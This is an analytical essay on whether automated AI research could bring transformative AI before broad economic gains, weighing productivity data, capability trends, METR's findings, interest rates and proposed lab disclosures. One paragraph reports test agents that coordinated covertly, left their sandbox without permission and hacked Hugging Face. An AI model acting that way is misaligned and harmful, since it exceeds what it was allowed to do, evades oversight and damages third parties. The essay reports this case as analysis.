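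The median is short partly because of an assumption that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than other work. By the time AI can do 20% of ordinary cognitive tasks, it may already be doing much of the research that improves AI.

A three-year gap would leave little time for economic effects to appear in between. Davidson calculates that AI at the 20% stage could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, or roughly a tenth, if firms used it wherever it was profitable. That would take time, and the framework does not include delays in deployment. Firms could still be installing the earlier systems when a lab finished one able to do all cognitive work.

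Davidson and Jones could both be largely right, because Davidson's three-year figure is about what AI could do, while Jones's projections are about what the economy produces. Full cognitive automation also wouldn't cover physical work. Davidson's framework therefore gives more support to the idea that very capable AI could arrive soon after partly useful AI than to the idea that output would then rise sharply.

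Davidson's later work, such as his 2026 model with Halperin and others, puts more emphasis on how strong the feedback loops are than on the time between 20% and 100%. His 2023 framework left out data, but in a later paper he, Chan and their colleagues say that data could hold back progress in some fields much more than in others. That makes a smooth climb from 20% to 100% less certain, because the last tasks may be the ones for which labs have the least data.

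### Effects that need little adoption

Some effects do not depend on firms or households choosing to use AI. A hacker with AI can attack a company that has not bought any, as long as there is a way into its computers. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests that each was supposed to do in isolation. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in was very far from transforming the world, but it affected another company before anyone outside OpenAI had adopted the agents.

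Weak links make this kind of harm worse. Improving one task does little for the economy if other tasks stay the same, but disrupting one essential task can stop everything that depends on it. Jones therefore expects AI's large benefits to come slowly but thinks its harms could come quickly, for example if someone used an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system.

Defenders can use AI too. Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence might keep pace with each other in largely digital fields, because both could move at the speed of AI. But after defenders find a flaw, thousands of organisations may have to install the fix, and an attacker needs to find only one that has not.

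The imbalance could be larger in biology. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured, distributed and given to each person. Someone would still have to make the virus, so even this route depends on some physical work.

Military uses fall in between, because one government has to adopt them rather than thousands of firms. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, particularly in cyberspace. This might not meet Cotra's economic test but could still bring about what Kokotajlo calls the point of no return. The labs-first view is therefore easier to defend as a claim about power or catastrophe than about prosperity.

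### What superhuman AI might not speed up

Most of the benefits people hope for from AI depend on the outside world much more than AI research does, which is why Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much. They also think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. Which outcome is more likely depends on how much of the delay comes from a shortage of good ideas.

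Suppose a new drug takes three years to design and seven years to test and approve. An AI that designed it instantly would cut the total from ten years to seven. It could save more time by choosing drugs less likely to fail, or by designing trials that needed fewer patients, but researchers would still have to wait years to see whether the drug caused long-term harm.

AI could increase the number of new drugs much more than it shortens the time each one takes. If AI designed a hundred promising drugs at once, researchers could test them side by side, and many might become available in the seventh year. Health statistics would barely change until then. Testing them all at once would also require enough patients, clinics and drug factories for a hundred sets of trials, which an AI lab cannot supply by improving its algorithms.

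## Which observations would tell the views apart

An observation supports a view only if it is more likely under that view than under the rival views. Ordinary productivity growth therefore counts against an early transformation only if such a transformation should have changed the figures by now. Bayes's theorem gives the size of the effect by multiplying the probability of each view by the probability of the observation if that view is right, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

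### What flat productivity shows

Suppose someone considers three possibilities, leaving aside a transformation in the 2030s. The probabilities are illustrative, and "flat" means growth near the post-war average of about 2% a year.

| Possibility | Chance of flat figures in 2026 | Probability beforehand | After flat figures | After a boom instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labs-first transformation by 2029 | 0.90 | 25% | 27% | 16% |
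| No transformation before 2040 | 0.95 | 60% | 68% | 19% |
| Broad automation transforms the economy by 2029 | 0.30 | 15% | 5% | 66% |

For the labs-first row, the calculation after flat figures is:

(0.25 × 0.90) / (0.25 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.30) ≈ 27%

Flat productivity figures barely separate the first two possibilities, because they are likely under both. They count heavily against early broad automation, whose probability falls from 15% to 5%. The total chance of a transformation by 2029 falls from 40% to 32%, so the argument from productivity has some force, but all of that fall comes from broad automation. Someone who started with 35% on labs-first and 5% on broad automation would see the total fall only from 40% to 37%.

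A boom would have been much more informative than its absence, since only one of the three possibilities made a boom likely.

The result changes if the labs-first view also predicts some economic gains along the way, for example from selling coding tools. Suppose the probability of flat productivity figures under that view is then 0.60 instead of 0.90. The probability of the labs-first view falls from 25% to 20%, and the chance of no transformation before 2040 rises to 75%. For 2026, 0.90 seems more accurate, because AI services are still only about 1% of American GDP. By 2028 the industry could be several times as large, and another flat year would then be stronger evidence against the labs-first view. That evidence would partly overlap with the earlier evidence, though, because whatever kept productivity flat in one year may well do so in the next.

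The common-limits view has no row because it does not set a date. On this view, research and ordinary work will speed up together or not at all, so productivity figures can test it only alongside evidence from the labs. For example, AI might double the pace of research while productivity stayed flat. If that combination had a probability of 0.6 on the labs-first view and 0.1 on the common-limits view, observing it would multiply the odds of labs-first against common-limits by six.

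### Signs of faster research

Faster research would leave several signs, and the clearest ones are mostly inside the labs:

| Sign | Who can see it | What else could cause it | When it appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A steeper capability trend | Anyone, for released models | More training compute, new training methods, different tests | Months after the research behind it |
| Faster algorithmic gains at fixed compute | Labs, and outsiders roughly | Better data, bigger experiments | After labs train and test new models |
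| More spending on research agents | Labs, and investors in part | Cheap spare compute, waste | Possibly before research speeds up |
| A wider gap between internal and released models | Labs and any evaluators they admit | Safety checks, secrecy, too few chips to serve customers | Immediately inside a lab, but only after release for outsiders |

The capability trend is the only one outsiders can follow closely. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or nearly 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates the trend at about 15 points a year since April 2024 and 14 since September 2024. The rate nearly doubled in 2024 but has not clearly risen since.

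A steady trend is evidence against a large, sustained speedup, but it doesn't rule out a recent or small one. If software accounts for half of AI progress and AI makes software improve twice as fast, a rate of 15 points a year becomes 22.5. Over the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra, the index would have risen by about 24 points instead of 17, so a doubling that lasted the whole period looks unlikely. A doubling that began only five months before Astra would have added about 3 points, which would be hard to tell from one unusually good model. The 8% gain in the earlier worked example would raise the rate from 15 to 16.2, which would be almost impossible to detect.

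A steady trend might also mean that AI's help is offsetting the growing difficulty of research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more in research spending than the last.

A steeper trend would not prove that AI had sped up research. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, matheus popst points out that the index accelerated at least 18 months before AI coding tools began to help researchers much. The commenter suggests that labs were scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point, which could give a temporary boost. The evidence for when the tools became useful is anecdotal, but the order of events is a good reason not to credit AI with the 2024 acceleration.

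The choice of tests matters too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reports that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on the existing trend in Epoch AI's index. On Anthropic's version of the index, the model seemed to represent about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version includes more coding and agent tasks, while difficult mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's at the top end. He thinks coding by agents matters more than mathematics for starting a feedback loop. If he is right about why the two versions differ, a loop could begin without showing in the public index. But faster progress in coding alone would be weak evidence about AI's abilities in the wider economy.

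### Naam, Amodei and METR's report

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues that AI already helps to improve itself, but that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times as strong to sustain itself. His reasons include the steady trend in capabilities, diminishing returns, and OpenAI's evidence that AI automates only short pieces of research. He still expects AI to advance much faster than nearly any other technology, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

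Naam's lower figure is close to one estimate from the model in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. In that model, the loop needs each extra ECI point to add 15% to research effort. The earlier figure of 3%, which assumes a labour exponent of one third, is a fifth of what is needed, while the more generous 9% is three fifths. Naam's conclusion is therefore reasonable, but how far the loop falls short depends heavily on how much extra labour helps when experiments are scarce.

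In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This contradicts Naam less than it appears to, because people use the term differently. In a research note on the economics of recursive self-improvement, METR staff explain that some people use it for any feedback from better models to further improvements. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people. Naam accepts that better models are already contributing to further improvements, but he doubts that even AI improving itself without people would cause runaway growth.

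METR's later report on Anthropic is more direct evidence. According to Noahpinion, METR examined an acceleration in Anthropic's progress in late 2025 and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. However, the report uses data that outsiders cannot check and measures progress on Anthropic's own index. More experiments, better data and a much larger staff could also have caused some of the acceleration, and the 80% estimate depends on METR's judgement of how much these contributed.

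Anthropic has also acknowledged that its progress could now be twice as fast as in 2024–2025, according to the journalist Leighton Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*. In August it had said only that it did not yet believe AI had made the work go twice as fast. The two statements are compatible. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before:

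2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

AI would then be multiplying the pace by about 1.7, which is a large effect but less than a doubling. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as AI that fully automates its own improvement. The pace could double long before AI reaches that point, so Woodhouse goes too far in concluding that Anthropic has largely met its own definition.

Several forecasters changed their minds after METR's report. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6–12 months. That would leave no time for the years of economic growth that Christiano predicted in 2018 would come first. Dwarkesh Patel, whose doubts about AI's ability to learn on the job did much to popularise the common-limits view, now argues that AI research resembles mathematics. AI became extremely good at mathematics within a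 few years, partly by persistently pursuing easy gains that people had missed, and he expects the same in AI research soon.

Mowshowitz asks what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. Someone who already believed the company's accounts of its own progress expected such a report and should have changed their view little, while someone who suspected exaggeration had more reason to change theirs. The forecasters who changed their minds were reacting to the same report, so their changes of mind are not independent pieces of evidence.

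METR's findings favour the labs-first view over the common-limits view, because research seems to have sped up at a frontier lab while national productivity grew normally. They are weaker evidence that the speed-up will sustain itself or produce broad abilities.

### Algorithms, spending and unreleased models

Algorithmic gains at fixed compute are a cleaner measure than the capability trend because they exclude the effect of larger training runs. If the compute needed for a given capability now falls to a third of its previous level each year, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would make it fall to a ninth.

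Yet existing estimates would not reliably reveal such a change. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of how fast algorithms improve across the whole of model development, one of 3.5-fold a year and the other of tenfold. These estimates come from different methods, and they differ by about as much as a doubling of the pace would produce. To detect a change, outsiders would need to apply one method year after year, but their estimates of training compute have become uncertain for models since 2024, when many labs stopped publishing the figures. A lab could measure the change much more easily by retraining models of several sizes with old and new algorithms.

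The measure can also show algorithms improving quickly when AI is gaining no new capabilities, as Chan and colleagues explain in their March 2026 paper on measuring automation. For example, the compute needed to score 50% on a test might fall every year while the best possible score stays at 75%.

Knowing which algorithms are improving would help tell the views apart. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and less with new model designs. Some of the easier gains are limited. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double in speed. A burst of such gains would look like the start of an explosion and then stop, so faster progress in model designs would be better evidence of a lasting acceleration.

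Forecasters have put probabilities on a measurable version of the question. In an August 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Effective compute includes hardware growth, so labs could reach that threshold partly by buying far more chips.

How a lab uses its compute could change before capabilities do, because the lab can move compute to research agents as soon as it trusts them. The most useful comparison is between the compute a lab uses to run models internally and what it uses to serve customers. If both grow at the same rate, the company may just be expanding. If internal use grows much faster, AI is probably doing more of the research, though staff may also be wasting spare capacity. OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of research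 compute going to coding agents would be strong evidence if the company had published the starting level.

Total spending on compute is a weaker sign, since bigger training runs and more expensive chips also raise it. Chan and colleagues mention a broader measure from Trammell, the network-adjusted capital share, which measures how far a process could continue without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. In a simplified example, a lab spends $90 million on compute and $10 million on staff, but 40% of the compute money eventually pays workers at chip makers, builders and power companies. Capital's ordinary share is 90%, while its share after counting those workers is 54%. If the first figure rose towards 100% and the second did not, the labs would have automated their research but would still depend on workers elsewhere in the economy. On the economy-first view, that dependence is the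 main obstacle.

The gap between internal and released models depends on how fast models improve and how long labs wait to release them. At 15 ECI points a year, a lab that keeps each model to itself for four months is 5 points ahead of what the public can use. That gap grows to 10 points if progress doubles, or if progress is unchanged and safety checks extend the delay to eight months. An outsider who knew only the size of the gap could not tell these cases apart, so the dates when labs finish and first use their models matter as much as the scores.

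### Interest rates

Long-term interest rates might give an earlier warning, because they depend on what investors expect. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that both good and bad outcomes from transformative AI should raise real rates (rates after inflation). People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die soon, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract money.

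In a standard simple model, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. The real rate is then roughly:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + expected growth

With impatience at 1% and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. The table shows how the yearly rate on a ten-year bond would change if investors saw some chance that growth would jump to 30% a year after three years, or that everyone would die before the bond paid out:

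| Probability | Growth jumps to 30% | Extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 6.0% |

Even a modest probability of transformative AI soon should therefore raise interest rates noticeably. When the three economists first made this argument in January 2023, they concluded that rates were too low for markets to be expecting it.

Real interest rates, measured by the yields on inflation-protected government bonds, are public and could move years before productivity does. But government borrowing and central-bank policy also move them, as would heavy borrowing to build data centres. Low rates show what investors believe, and most investors know less than lab staff about what happens inside the labs. Rates also can't show which route investors expect, since broad automation by 2029 would raise them just as a labs-first transformation would. They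 are most useful if productivity stays flat, which would leave an early labs-first transformation and no transformation before 2040 nearly tied. High real rates that government borrowing and monetary policy could not explain would then favour the early transformation.

### What labs could disclose

In a March 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research, how fast AI is progressing and whether people can still oversee the work. Some come from experiments, such as comparing teams of people, teams of AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks, and others from staff surveys or company records. For example, labs could use software to track how researchers divide their time. A large shift from writing code to directing and reviewing agents would be better evidence of automation than a benchmark score.

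Two of the measures cover decisions that statistics on code miss. One is a survey of AI's part in major choices, such as launching a training run or dividing compute among teams. The other is a list of actions that AI systems may take without human approval. The two are more useful together, because the list can mislead if staff approve everything without reviewing it.

Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures would show automation only after it had happened. If progress depended on one remaining human task, such as setting the direction of research, automating that task might speed up progress dramatically but change most of the measures very little. Companies might also understate automation if they feared government intervention.

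Cunningham and colleagues focus on measuring whether acceleration can sustain itself. Ideally, a lab would randomly vary how much labour and compute its teams get and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so they suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The managers' answers would help most if the survey also asked about larger changes. Suppose labour starts with one third of the weight in research. The table shows the gain in research effort if labour can replace experiments moderately well (an elasticity of substitution of 1) or poorly (0.5):

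| Change in a team's resources | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twice the researchers | 26% | 20% |
| Twice the compute | 59% | 50% |
| Ten times the researchers | 115% | 43% |

Few managers could tell a 26% gain from a 20% one. They might be able to tell 115% from 43%, though they would have less experience to judge from. Giving some teams ten times as many agents would measure the gain directly.

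METR writes in a research note that labs have published a lot of useful data over the past six months and could publish much more. Its staff do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In their later paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues find that mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI for research inside labs or do not specify which indicators to report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

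The March paper proposes standard reports to governments and independent auditors on how labs divide research spending, how fast their algorithms improve and what share of research contributions comes from AI. Some of these figures would reveal a lab's strategy to its competitors, so the paper suggests keeping the reports confidential, with governments possibly publishing only industry totals. Those totals could show whether research was speeding up without revealing which lab was ahead, but they might hide a sudden acceleration at a single lab.
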